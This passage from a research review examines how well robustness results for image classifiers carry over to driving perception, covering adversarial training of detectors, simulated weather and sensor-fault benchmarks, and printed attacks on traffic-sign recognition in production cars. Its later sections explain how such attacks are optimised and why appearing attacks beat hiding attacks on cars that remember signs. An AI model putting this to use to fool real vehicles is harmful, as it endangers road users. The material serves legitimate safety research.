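Taori and colleagues found at most a weak link between robustness scores on artificial shifts and those on natural shifts, but their video tests gave a more favourable result. They took video frames that look nearly the same to a person and scored each model on its worst frame within a 20-frame neighbourhood. Adversarially trained models did 6.7 and 4.9 points better on two video collections than their accuracy would predict. They were also more consistent from frame to frame, but they started from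 a lower accuracy, and on the worst frames they were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points worse than the same kind of network after ordinary training.

Scores on corruption tests match real-world performance more closely when the tests use street scenes from the start. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic segmentation models, which assign a class such as road or pedestrian to every pixel. The models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images, then tested on Cityscapes images altered with the 15 filters of CIFAR-10-C and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The average score under the filters correlated at 0.759 with the score on the real photographs.

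The correlation between artificial and real conditions was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog. The brightness filter, the closest one to darkness, had a correlation of 0.270 with real night. Unlike Taori and colleagues, Agnihotri's group didn't subtract the effect of ordinary accuracy, so part of the overall correlation may only reflect that more accurate models do better in all conditions. This matters when deciding whether a robustness technique works, but hardly at all when choosing between two models.

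### Adversarial training for detectors

The method that leads the CIFAR-10 tables helps detectors but has a drawback. To apply it, researchers replace the classification loss with a detection loss. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) describes a detection loss that adds two penalties for every object in the image, one for a wrong class and one for a wrong box. An attacker can increase either penalty or both.

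Li and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes of object. They allowed the attack to change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. The detector's average precision was 80.4 on unaltered images and 0.1 when the attack targeted the classes. Adversarial training of the detector raised its precision under attack to 19.0 but lowered it on unaltered images to 58.5. Both scores were higher, at 32.2 and 69.7, when training started from a backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, that had already gone through adversarial training on ImageNet. This is good evidence that robustness can carry over from classifying images to detecting objects, although ImageNet and PASCAL VOC both consist of everyday photographs and the attack was of the same type.

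The lost accuracy probably comes from adversarially training the detector, not from the robust backbone. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) gave such backbones ordinary detection training and found that they did better on unaltered images than standard backbones. Li and colleagues also found overestimates of robustness like those on CIFAR-10. Changing only the attack's step size reduced one published defence's score under attack from the reported 41.5 to 0.7.

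More recent work on a related task has reduced the loss of accuracy on unaltered images. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studies networks that recognise a location from a photograph, and measures how often the network's first match is correct. With plain adversarial training, neither of the two networks tested gained any robustness without losing more than 5 points on unaltered images. The paper's method reached 47.3% and 55.3% under attack while losing 4.6 and 4.7 points. Plain training eventually reached 56.1% and 58.3% under attack, but it had to lose at least 13 points on unaltered images to overtake the new method.

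*A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) reports that adversarial training raised the mAP of the SECOND detector from 49.3% to 84.99% on the driving dataset KITTI under an attack that shifts points. The training made some detectors worse on unaltered point clouds. Newer designs still need such training. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent LiDAR detectors are as vulnerable to attacks as their predecessors, despite better detection scores.

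Studies of camera-based 3D detectors partly disagree about which designs are most robust. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023) found that detectors which first convert the images into a map seen from above do better than others on clean images but worse under attack. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (2023) found them about as vulnerable as others to general attacks and more robust to attacks on position. Such comparisons are difficult because an attack may succeed because it is strong rather than because the detector is weak. *Hi-ALPS* (2025) points this out for LiDAR detectors and therefore tests them at increasing levels of perturbation.

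All these gains depend on the attack used in training. *LipSSD* (2026) notes that adversarial training for detectors usually relies on one attack objective, budget and loss, which may make it less effective against unseen attacks. Training on patches uses a different kind of attack but has the same dependence. *Adv3D* (2023), for instance, pastes ready-made adversarial patches into 30% of the training images for camera-based 3D detectors.

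Whether the protection is worth the lost accuracy depends on how much harm errors do. Suppose an attacker alters a fraction *q* of all images, and assume that average precision can be averaged across altered and unaltered images. The ordinary Faster R-CNN then scores 80.4(1 − *q*) + 0.1*q*, and the better of the two robust ones scores 69.7(1 − *q*) + 32.2*q*. The robust detector scores higher only if *q* is above 25%, and attackers don't alter that many images on ordinary roads.

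An attacker chooses when to attack, and hiding one lorry in the car's lane from the detector can matter more than making the boxes around thousands of parked cars slightly less accurate. Neither average precision nor CIFAR-10 accuracy accounts for such differences. On CIFAR-10, mistaking a cat for a dog counts exactly as much as mistaking a truck for a bird.

### The missing direct test

A direct test would be to train driving detectors using a range of methods with known CIFAR-10 scores, then check whether the methods that rank high on CIFAR-10 also rank high on driving. No published study appears to have done this, for CIFAR-10 or for MNIST, so transfer from small images to driving has been neither shown nor ruled out. The existing negative results concern narrower claims. Kang and colleagues showed that a higher ℓ∞ score does not always mean more robustness to other attacks, and Taori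 and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes does little to predict robustness to new photographs.

In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) came closest to a direct test. They adapted ImageNet networks to detection, segmentation and CIFAR-10 classification, and measured how much of their performance the networks lost under the usual 15 corruptions. When they froze the backbone and trained only the detection part, robustness carried over well. Under noise, the ordinary network lost 36% of its detection score, compared with 16% for the network with the strongest robustness training.

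When Yamada and Otani retrained the whole network, as developers usually do, the robust networks kept an advantage in detection and segmentation, but the Swin Transformer, an undefended network with a different architecture, lost even less performance. On CIFAR-10, the advantage disappeared and the ordinary network did best. They also compared four adversarially trained networks with different perturbation budgets. The network with the smallest budget lost the least performance on corrupted ImageNet images, but after retraining it lost the most in both detection and segmentation.

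## How much do weather, faulty sensors and misalignment degrade perception?

Researchers can test driving perception directly instead of extrapolating from results on small images. Most such tests follow ImageNet-C by adding simulated corruptions to clear recordings from a road dataset such as KITTI or nuScenes, then measuring how much worse a detector performs. How far to trust the results depends on how accurately the simulation reproduces the effects of weather and faults on a sensor.

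### What reaches the sensor

Fog weakens a LiDAR pulse on the way out and again on the way back. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, model the echo from a solid object at distance *R* as

$$P_{\text{fog}} = e^{-2\alpha R}\, P_{\text{clear}}$$

where *P* is the power that the sensor receives and α is the attenuation coefficient, the rate at which fog removes light per metre. It is roughly 3 divided by the visibility, so a visibility of 50 m gives α = 0.06 per metre. For a lorry 30 m ahead, the exponent is 2 × 0.06 × 30 = 3.6, and e⁻³·⁶ is 0.027. The echo arrives with about 3% of its clear-weather power. At 10 m it would keep 30%, and at 50 m only 0.25%. The light that a camera uses crosses the fog once, so about 17% of the lorry's contrast survives at 30 m if the fog weakens visible light at the same rate.

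Fog also sends back echoes. If the sensor reports only the strongest echo and the lorry's has become weaker than the fog's, the sensor puts the point in mid-air at the wrong distance. Hahner and colleagues saw many of these false points where a beam met open space, but few where it soon hit something solid, such as a hillside, so the false points tend to appear in directions that are actually free. Some LiDARs can also report the last echo of each pulse, which reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

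*Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) simulates wet roads and crosstalk as well as snow, dirt and dark surfaces. Wet roads weaken the LiDAR pulse, so points on the ground disappear. Crosstalk occurs when pulses from other cars' LiDARs add stray points.

Camera and LiDAR data can also be misaligned when both sensors work perfectly. A fused detector, which combines the two, has to match each LiDAR point to the right part of the image. If the calibration between the sensors is off by 1 degree, a point 50 m away lands 0.9 m to the side, and at 3 degrees the error is 2.6 m. The makers of one driving dataset had to recalibrate almost every day, according to *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023).

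Timing causes similar errors. If a car is travelling at 100 km/h and one sensor's frame arrives 0.1 seconds late, the two sensors' positions for a parked lorry differ by 2.8 m. Even a single LiDAR has this problem, because at 20 sweeps a second, each sweep takes 50 milliseconds, and the car moves 1.4 m in that time. Software corrects the points using an estimate of the car's motion, and an error in that estimate distorts the whole point cloud.

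### Which detectors lose most

Dong and colleagues simulated 27 corruptions, each at five severities, on KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo dataset. They called the results KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, and ran 24 detectors on them. The correct boxes stay the same throughout, because a lorry is still there when the LiDAR can't see it. Their measure of fragility is relative corruption error, the share of its clean score that a detector loses:

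$$\text{RCE} = \frac{\text{AP}_{\text{clean}} - \text{AP}_{\text{cor}}}{\text{AP}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Relative corruption error (RCE) is the share of a detector's score on the original recordings that it loses on average across all corruptions and severities. BEVFormer, a camera-only detector, has an mAP of 41.65 on nuScenes and averages 22.79 on the corrupted version, nuScenes-C. Its RCE is therefore (41.65 − 22.79)/41.65, or 45%.

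The table compares BEVFormer (cameras only), CenterPoint (LiDAR only) and BEVFusion (both). The values are mAP on nuScenes-C, averaged over the five severities. A dash means the corruption doesn't apply.

| Corruption | CenterPoint (LiDAR) | BEVFormer (camera) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.28 | 41.65 | 68.45 |
| Snow | 55.90 | 5.73 | 62.84 |
| Rain | 56.08 | 24.97 | 66.13 |
| Fog | 43.78 | 32.76 | 54.10 |
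| Strong sunlight | 54.20 | 41.68 | 64.42 |
| Gaussian noise in the images | – | 15.04 | 64.44 |
| Part of the LiDAR's field of view lost | 20.84 | – | 27.17 |
| Error in motion compensation | 11.02 | – | 27.57 |
| Camera and LiDAR out of step in time | – | – | 49.02 |

In this test, the performance of all four camera-only detectors fell by between 45% and 57% on average, while that of the LiDAR-only and fused detectors fell by less than 20%. These averages make the fused detectors look slightly more robust than they are, because they include image noise, which hardly affects a detector that also has LiDAR. Fog affected detectors more evenly, reducing the performance of each of the three in the table by between 21% and 26%. BEVFormer lost no performance in strong sunlight, but this may only be because the simulated sunlight was mild.

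For detectors with LiDAR, the worst corruptions distort or remove large parts of the point cloud. Simulated errors in motion compensation reduced CenterPoint's score by 81%. These errors reach several degrees of rotation, which seems large for a working positioning system, so the size of the drop is partly due to how severe the testers made them.

The result for the lost field of view is harder to dismiss. All six cameras still worked, but BEVFusion couldn't make good use of their images alone. It scored 27.17, about 14 points less than BEVFormer, which uses no LiDAR.

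Adding a camera can make a LiDAR detector less robust to bad weather. On KITTI-C, simulated fog lowered average precision on cars from 84.39 to 79.47 for PV-RCNN, which uses only LiDAR, and from 85.88 to 44.55 for Focals Conv, which also uses camera images. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern for snow. When a corruption affects both sensors, the fused detector receives bad data from both.

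Robustness also depends on how a detector combines its sensors. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested five detectors that fuse LiDAR and camera data on ten corruptions at three severities, and measured how much of its nuScenes detection score each one kept. This score combines mAP with errors in properties such as size and heading. The detectors kept 80% to 87% on average. When the LiDAR was cut from 32 beams to 16, 8 or 4, they kept 63% to 79%. When frames from several cameras went missing at random, four of the five kept at least 95%, which is more evidence that such detectors rely mainly on LiDAR.

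DeepInteraction, the least robust of the five models, mixes camera and LiDAR features early and gives them equal weight, so an error in either can spread. SparseFusion, the second most robust, runs a separate detection branch for each sensor and combines them late. TransFusion first estimates object locations from the point cloud alone, which Beemelmanns and colleagues blame for its large performance losses when LiDAR beams are missing.

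The two studies report very different effects of sensor misalignment. TransFusion lost 0.2 points of mAP under spatial misalignment on nuScenes-C, but 31% of its detection score in the test by Beemelmanns and colleagues. On KITTI-C, the two fused detectors lost half their score or more. Part of the gap may arise because Dong and colleagues disturbed only the calibration between the sensors, whereas Beemelmanns and colleagues count misalignment as a disturbance of the LiDAR data itself.

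### Are more accurate detectors more robust?

Dong and colleagues found that detectors that score higher on clean data also score higher on corrupted data. *RoboBEV* (2023) reached a similar conclusion for cameras. It introduced eight corruptions of camera images at three severities, and an extended version, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), applied them to 33 models. The designers chose the severities to avoid very large drops in score, so the scores are useful for comparing models but don't show where a model stops working.

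*Robo3D*, which covers 34 LiDAR models and eight corruptions, is less encouraging. Kong and colleagues also measured the share of its clean score that each model keeps under corruption, and this share stayed flat or fell as clean scores rose. The findings are compatible, because a detector with a higher clean score usually also scores higher under corruption but may lose just as large a fraction of its score.

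Rankings also change with the sensor used to record the data. *Robo3D* scores a model's errors relative to a baseline's, which are set at 100. GFNet, which assigns a class to every LiDAR point, scored 108.7 on one dataset and 92.6 on nuScenes, where it was the best model tested. Under crosstalk, it made almost twice as many errors as the baseline on the first dataset and fewer than half as many on nuScenes. A carmaker that changes its LiDAR can't assume that the old robustness ranking still holds.

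Later benchmarks extend the same method. *MSC-Bench* (2025) applies 16 corruptions to six sensor-fusion detectors and four systems that draw road maps from sensor data. The 27 corruptions from 2023 are still used, for instance in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026). Comparing scores across papers is risky, though. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) treats published results only as context because corruption recipes, severities, trained models and scoring software all differ.

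Most of these tests apply one corruption at a time, but a winter drive may combine snow, a dirty sensor and low sun. When Dong and colleagues added noise to the camera and LiDAR together, Focals Conv did worse than LiDAR-only detectors. Robustness has also become the subject of competitions, including one that Kong, Xie and colleagues (2024) describe in *The RoboDrive Challenge*. Its 2025 successor drew 143 teams. Two of the successor's five tracks tested 3D detection, one with sensors mounted in different positions and the other across different vehicles and robots. According to *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), the top entries beat strong baselines, but combined shifts remain an open problem.

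### Does simulated weather predict real weather?

Seeing Through Fog, a dataset recorded in bad weather, has separate test sets for clear weather (1,847 scenes), light fog (946) and dense fog (786). Hahner and colleagues trained PV-RCNN on the dataset's clear-weather recordings. The model's average precision for cars was 77.05 in clear weather, 70.17 in light fog (9% lower) and 46.00 in dense fog (40% lower).

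The simulated fog in KITTI-C, which builds on the Hahner group's model, lowered PV-RCNN's score for cars by only 6%, but its score for pedestrians fell from 54.49 to 0.67. In real dense fog, PV-RCNN still scored 41.92 for pedestrians. The simulation looks too mild for cars and much too harsh for pedestrians. The two tests differ in training data, fog density and how closely a predicted box has to match the true one, so neither the car nor the pedestrian comparison isolates the simulator's error. But denser fog or stricter matching should shift the scores for both classes in the same direction.

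Dong and colleagues argue that simulated and real weather give consistent results. Their rain scores on nuScenes, which contains real rain, support this for LiDAR. CenterPoint scored 56.08 in simulated rain and 54.20 in real rain. The simulation fails for cameras, as BEVFormer scored 24.97 in simulated rain but 43.95 in real rain, slightly above its 41.02 in sunny scenes. The simulated rain still ranked the camera detectors in roughly the right order, but it wrongly indicated that rain lowers their scores. Agnihotri's group similarly found that the image filters for fog predicted performance in real fog poorly.

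Real recordings can also mislead, because they don't keep the scene fixed as simulation does. CenterPoint fell from 56.69 by day to 30.98 at night, although LiDAR supplies its own light, so the night scenes must differ from the day scenes in something besides darkness, perhaps in the objects they contain. Dong and colleagues raise the same problem with dedicated bad-weather datasets, which differ in cities, cars and sensors as well as weather.

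Weather is hard to describe with a single number. Two fogs with the same visibility, for example, can contain droplets of different sizes and scatter LiDAR light differently. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) modelled the droplets explicitly and found that calculations from visibility alone overestimate how well objects are detected. In strong advection fog, which forms when moist air drifts over a cold surface, accuracy for cars fell by about 10%. *Adver-City* (2024), itself a simulated dataset, states that current simulators can't reproduce adverse weather accurately.

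The Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset (CADC) provides real LiDAR scans taken in snow. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) trained PV-RCNN on different mixtures of clear scans, simulated snow and real CADC snow. Real snow was the most valuable training data, and simulated snow helped most when combined with it. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (Anand, Lohani and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results for simulation. It trained a simulator to follow both physical rules and real data, and checked the simulated echo strengths against CADC for snow and the Boreas dataset for rain. Detectors trained on the simulator's output did about as well as detectors trained on real data. Matching echo strengths doesn't show that the simulator reproduces everything a snowstorm does to a scan, but it's a better check than whether a picture looks snowy.

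### What training and repair recover

Simulated fog can be useful for training even if it is a poor test. Hahner and colleagues added fog of random density to their clear training scans, and PV-RCNN's score for cars in real dense fog rose from 46.00 to 47.38. That recovers 1.4 of the 31 points lost between clear weather and dense fog. PointPillars, a weaker detector, gained more, rising from 35.23 to 39.14. In clear weather, scores fell by only 0.3 points for PV-RCNN and 0.1 for PointPillars, but PV-RCNN became slightly worse at finding pedestrians in dense fog. This training can teach a detector to ignore false LiDAR points, but it can't restore missing echoes.

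*WILD SAM* (2026) combines simulated weather with unlabelled real scans from rain and snow. It removes weather noise from the real scans, then uses a detector's own outputs as provisional labels for further training. This improved detection in real bad weather without requiring hand-drawn boxes for those scans, though developers still have to record them.

Augmentation, which alters training data so that a model depends less on its specifics, has given mixed results. Dong and colleagues tried several methods on detectors and found hardly any gain. Kong and colleagues had more success with methods that swap regions between LiDAR scans. On a model that labels individual points, this lowered the error score from 100 to 86.0 and raised the score on clean data from 62.8 to 69.2. It also helped their detector against every corruption except wet ground.

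Kong and colleagues then added two techniques of their own. One varies the size of the 3D cells that the model sorts the points into. The other trains two copies of the network together, one on the full point cloud and one on a cloud with many points deleted at random, and penalises differences between their outputs. The error score fell further, to 83.2, but performance on clean data dropped by 1.1 points.

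Other remedies change the data that a trained detector receives. Hahner and colleagues tried a filter that keeps only the points present in both the strongest and the last echoes, since a point that appears in just one is probably fog. The filter raised PV-RCNN's score for cars in dense fog by 0.2 points and PointPillars' by 0.6. *Repair Before You Fuse* repairs the data from a corrupted sensor before fusion, without changing the detector.

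When a sensor fails completely, there is no data to repair, but developers can prepare a detector for this by randomly withholding one sensor's data during training, so that it learns to work with the rest. CMT, the most robust detector in the test by Beemelmanns and colleagues, was trained this way and kept 87% of its score across all ten corruptions. But CMT also keeps camera and LiDAR data separate for longer than some of the other detectors, which may also contribute to its robustness, and Beemelmanns and colleagues don't claim that the training would help every design equally.

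*SB-BEVFusion* (2026) tested detectors with either the cameras or the LiDAR missing. Its own detector has an mAP of 67.4 with both sensors and 64.5 with LiDAR alone, which is 4% lower. UniBEV was the best detector with cameras alone, but its mAP of 35 was about half the best score with both sensors. When both sensors worked, UniBEV scored lower than SB-BEVFusion.

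## Do printed camera attacks work on real cars?

Fog and miscalibrated sensors degrade perception by accident, whereas an attacker can design a change to cause a particular error. The results on CIFAR-10 show how much damage such changes do when the attacker can edit the image file. Someone who wants passing cars to miss a stop sign can't edit the cars' image files, but can stick a printed pattern on the sign for their cameras to capture. Researchers call this a physical attack because it changes the scene or the sensor rather than the stored data.

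### From an image file to the road

A pattern that fools a model in a digital image can fail on the road for several reasons. A sign that spans 100 pixels at 10 m spans only 20 at 50 m, so each pixel averages an area that covered 25 pixels at 10 m, and fine detail disappears. The viewing angle skews the pattern, and sun and shade change its brightness. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list three more obstacles. Printers can't reproduce every colour. A camera may not register a change of a few brightness levels. Digital attacks usually alter the background too, but an attacker on the road can change the sign and not what is behind it.

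Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested how distance affects printed attacks. They altered 100 photographs of stop signs to fool YOLO, a widely used detector, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. Because the printed signs were small, these distances correspond to a few metres from a real sign on the road. At 0.5 m, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by the most effective attack. At 1.5 m it detected 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would miss an altered sign only over a small range of distances and would detect it correctly in most frames as it approached.

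The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. At 1.5 m, YOLO missed 72% of the ordinary signs, so the attack had few detections to suppress. Distance didn't always weaken the attacks. One attack on a sign classifier lowered recognition by 30% at 0.5 m and by 77% at 1.5 m, probably because its coarser pattern showed up better from further away. Lu and colleagues also computed each attack for a single view, and left open whether anyone could build a pattern that worked from most viewpoints.

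### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed how to build one. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for the pattern with the best average result over many simulated views:

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^{*}\mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\,t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is the original picture or surface, *x′* is the altered one and *y\** is the label the attacker wants. Each *t* is one way the camera might see the object, for instance rotated by 20 degrees, half the size and slightly darker. The attacker draws these views from the distribution *T*. *P* is the probability the network gives to *y\**. The distance *d* measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets how heavily the attacker penalizes that difference.

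At each step, the attacker samples new views, computes the gradient for each one and updates the attack using the average. Averaging cancels out changes that help at one distance but hurt at another, so the attack builds up changes that help from most viewpoints. The same kind of averaging defeated the randomised defences on CIFAR-10. For solid objects, *t* includes a program that renders the object from a chosen angle.

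Athalye and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs under random rotation, scaling, shifting, noise and brightness changes. On average, the network gave the attacker's label in 96.4% of the transformed views. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with altered surfaces and took 100 photographs of each from many angles. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and correctly in 2. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59 and correctly in 10.

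To work across a wider range of views, an attacker generally has to change the object more. For example, a pattern that only has to work when rotated by up to 30 degrees can be fainter than one that also has to work when shifted and rescaled.

Eykholt and colleagues applied the same idea to road signs. They averaged over both real photographs and simulated views of a sign, since a simulation may leave out some physical effects. They also confined the pattern to the sign's surface and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. In a laboratory, black and white stickers made a network classify a real stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit at all 15 combinations of distance and angle. When the team filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph, the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

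### The dispute over detectors

In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the videos from Eykholt's group, and both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The stickers had fooled a classifier, but the experimenters had cropped each image around the sign by hand and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes much of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find its own box, which rarely fits the sign exactly, so the pattern reaches the network at varying positions and sizes.

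Cropping explained only part of the attack's success. When Eykholt and colleagues replaced the careful crops with roughly random ones, one of their two classifiers still gave a wrong label 90% of the time and the attacker's chosen label 70% of the time.

In December, three of the four sceptics published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They found that a tiny change can hide a sign from a detector in a single image, but hiding it throughout a video takes a large change. They also printed three designs that had worked reliably when added to videos digitally, and drove past them. Two fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The third, which had by far the most extreme pattern, worked better, though the low contrast between the sign and the tree behind it may have helped.

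Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, then adapted their own attack. YOLO v2 divides an image into 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each, 1,805 in total. To hide a stop sign, the attacker has to push the highest stop-sign probability among all these boxes below the detection threshold, so the attack minimises

$$J(x) = \max_{s,\,b}\; P(\text{stop sign} \mid \text{cell } s,\ \text{box } b,\ \text{image } x)$$

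averaged over many views. Outdoors, a printed poster over the whole sign hid it from YOLO v2 in 72.5% of frames, and stickers did so in 63.5%. The same poster hid the sign from Faster R-CNN, for which nobody had designed it, in 85.9% of frames in the laboratory but only 40.2% outdoors.

Physical patterns that fool detectors do exist, which the sceptics had doubted, but they have to be large, as the sceptics had said. *ShapeShifter* (2018), another attack on Faster R-CNN, predicted that a person would probably notice its changes to a sign but would not mistake the sign for something else.

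The dispute also left open whether the attacks would affect a car. Eykholt and colleagues demonstrated their attacks at up to 30 feet (9 m) from the sign. A car travelling at 30 mph needs 18 m to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s², so it would have to detect the sign before entering the tested range to stop in time.

### Four production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on commercially available cars. They borrowed or rented four of these five models: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. To protect the manufacturers, they didn't disclose which model they had left out or which result belonged to which car. One car recognises both stop signs and speed limits, one recognises only stop signs, and two recognise only speed limits, giving five functions to attack.

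Wang and colleagues chose the three hiding attacks that had already fooled networks other than the one each was designed for in physical tests. The first was the 2018 detector attack by Eykholt's group, the second came from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), and the third, from 2022, had reportedly fooled one unnamed commercial car. None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang's group rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. On the original networks, the rebuilt versions hid signs about as often as the published ones or more often, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the later results.

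The attacks were black-box, so the team computed each pattern on a public detector, either YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN. For each of the 30 combinations of three attacks, two public detectors and five functions, they drove the car past the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, in afternoon sunshine. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or at the moment of passing a speed limit sign. All five functions recognised the unaltered signs every time.

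| Attack | Success on other networks in the original paper | Successful combinations on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Attack from 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed in every run. The other two were against the same car's stop-sign function, where two of the six patterns hid the sign in all three runs. No pattern worked on that car's speed-limit function. One of the two successful patterns came from the attack with the lowest reported transfer rate. Published success rates on academic networks therefore overstated the danger for most of the functions and understated it for one.

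### Every moment, or any moment

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars keep signs in memory. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the place where it had stood. In every run, three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking keeps an object for at most three seconds after losing it. These cars seem to store the sign with its location and delete it only after they have passed that spot.

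With such a memory, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because one detection is enough to store it. An appearing attack, which makes the car detect a sign that isn't there, has to succeed only once. If *hⱼ* and *aⱼ* are the chances that a hiding and an appearing attack succeed at moment *j*, and the moments are independent, the chances of success for the whole approach are

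$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} h_j, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - a_j), \qquad m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

The number of moments *m* depends on the distance *d* at which the car can first detect the sign, its speed *v* and the time *t* it needs to store a detection. If there are 20 moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment has an overall chance of success of 0.9²⁰, or 12%. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment has an overall chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

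Earlier papers, including *Seeing isn't Believing*, mostly reported the share of video frames in which an attack worked. When Wang and colleagues recalculated such results with their own measure, which scores an attack over a whole approach, the order of the attacks changed. The hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* worked in 87.1% of frames on the network it was designed for, about three times as often as the paper's appearing attack. Over a whole approach, the hiding attack scored 45.1% and the appearing attack 87.6%. The 2022 attack hid the sign in 47.5% of frames on average but in only 3.1% of those taken between 15 and 20 m away, which helped lower its whole-approach score to 5.2%.

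The formula predicts the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. Successive frames look alike, so an attack that works in one will often work in the next. If each attack either worked at every moment or failed at every moment, the 90% hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the 10% appearing attack 10%. The storage time *t* is also unknown, except that one second is enough. For a sign detectable at 30 m and a car travelling at 30 mph, the 90% hiding attack succeeds 79% of the time if *t* is 1 second (about two moments), but only 1% of the time if *t* is 0.05 seconds (45 moments). Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over that range of times and over three common speeds.

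Memory can't fully explain the failures on the parking roof either. One of the four cars showed no memory of signs, yet it resisted all six patterns the team tried on it. Its network may differ too much from the public detectors the team used to compute the patterns. Wang and colleagues therefore call memory only one potential major factor.

### How much the failures prove

A success rate of 6.67% is good evidence that published hiding attacks, used off the shelf, don't work on most cars. It is much weaker evidence that the cars are robust, because every pattern had to transfer from a public detector and none was fitted to the car it was meant to fool. Fitting can make a large difference. By the whole-approach measure, the hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* scored 45.1% on the network it was fitted to and 12.4% on six others. The other two attacks scored under 7% even on their own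 networks, but they were designed for a high average over all views, not for success at every distance. An attacker who knew about the memory could design for success at every distance, and Wang and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

The slow speed probably also helped the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the test approach of about 50 m, compared with under 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the network had six times as long to detect the sign at least once. Wang and colleagues also ran each combination only three times, and an attack that worked 63% of the time would still fail all three runs in one case out of 20. They reply that each run contains many chances of detection, that the results never varied between runs, and that 30 runs per combination would have taken so long that the light would have changed. Their estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition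 systems sold in the United States in 2023 is generous, because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four.

If memory makes appearing attacks easier, they should succeed more often on real cars, and the available evidence fits this. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or graffiti but that networks classify as road signs. On commercial systems from two leading car brands, these pictures succeeded 97% of the time, again without access to the cars' networks. The two studies share some researchers but differ in both the attack and its goal, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of memory. It also matters whether people see a sign in the picture, because a car that sees the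 same sign has hardly been fooled. In a user study by Ma and colleagues, 68% of participants took the images from an earlier generator-based attack for real signs.

Appearing errors can happen without an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues mention pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs printed on them. A car that stores a sign after detecting it once will keep a real sign in memory when a lorry blocks its view, but it may also store the sign on the shirt.

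Few studies have followed Wang's group in testing attacks on production cars. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which places its patterns along the edge of a sign, reports physical tests with A4 prints and academic classifiers, much as Lu and colleagues did eight years earlier.

### Road markings and projected light

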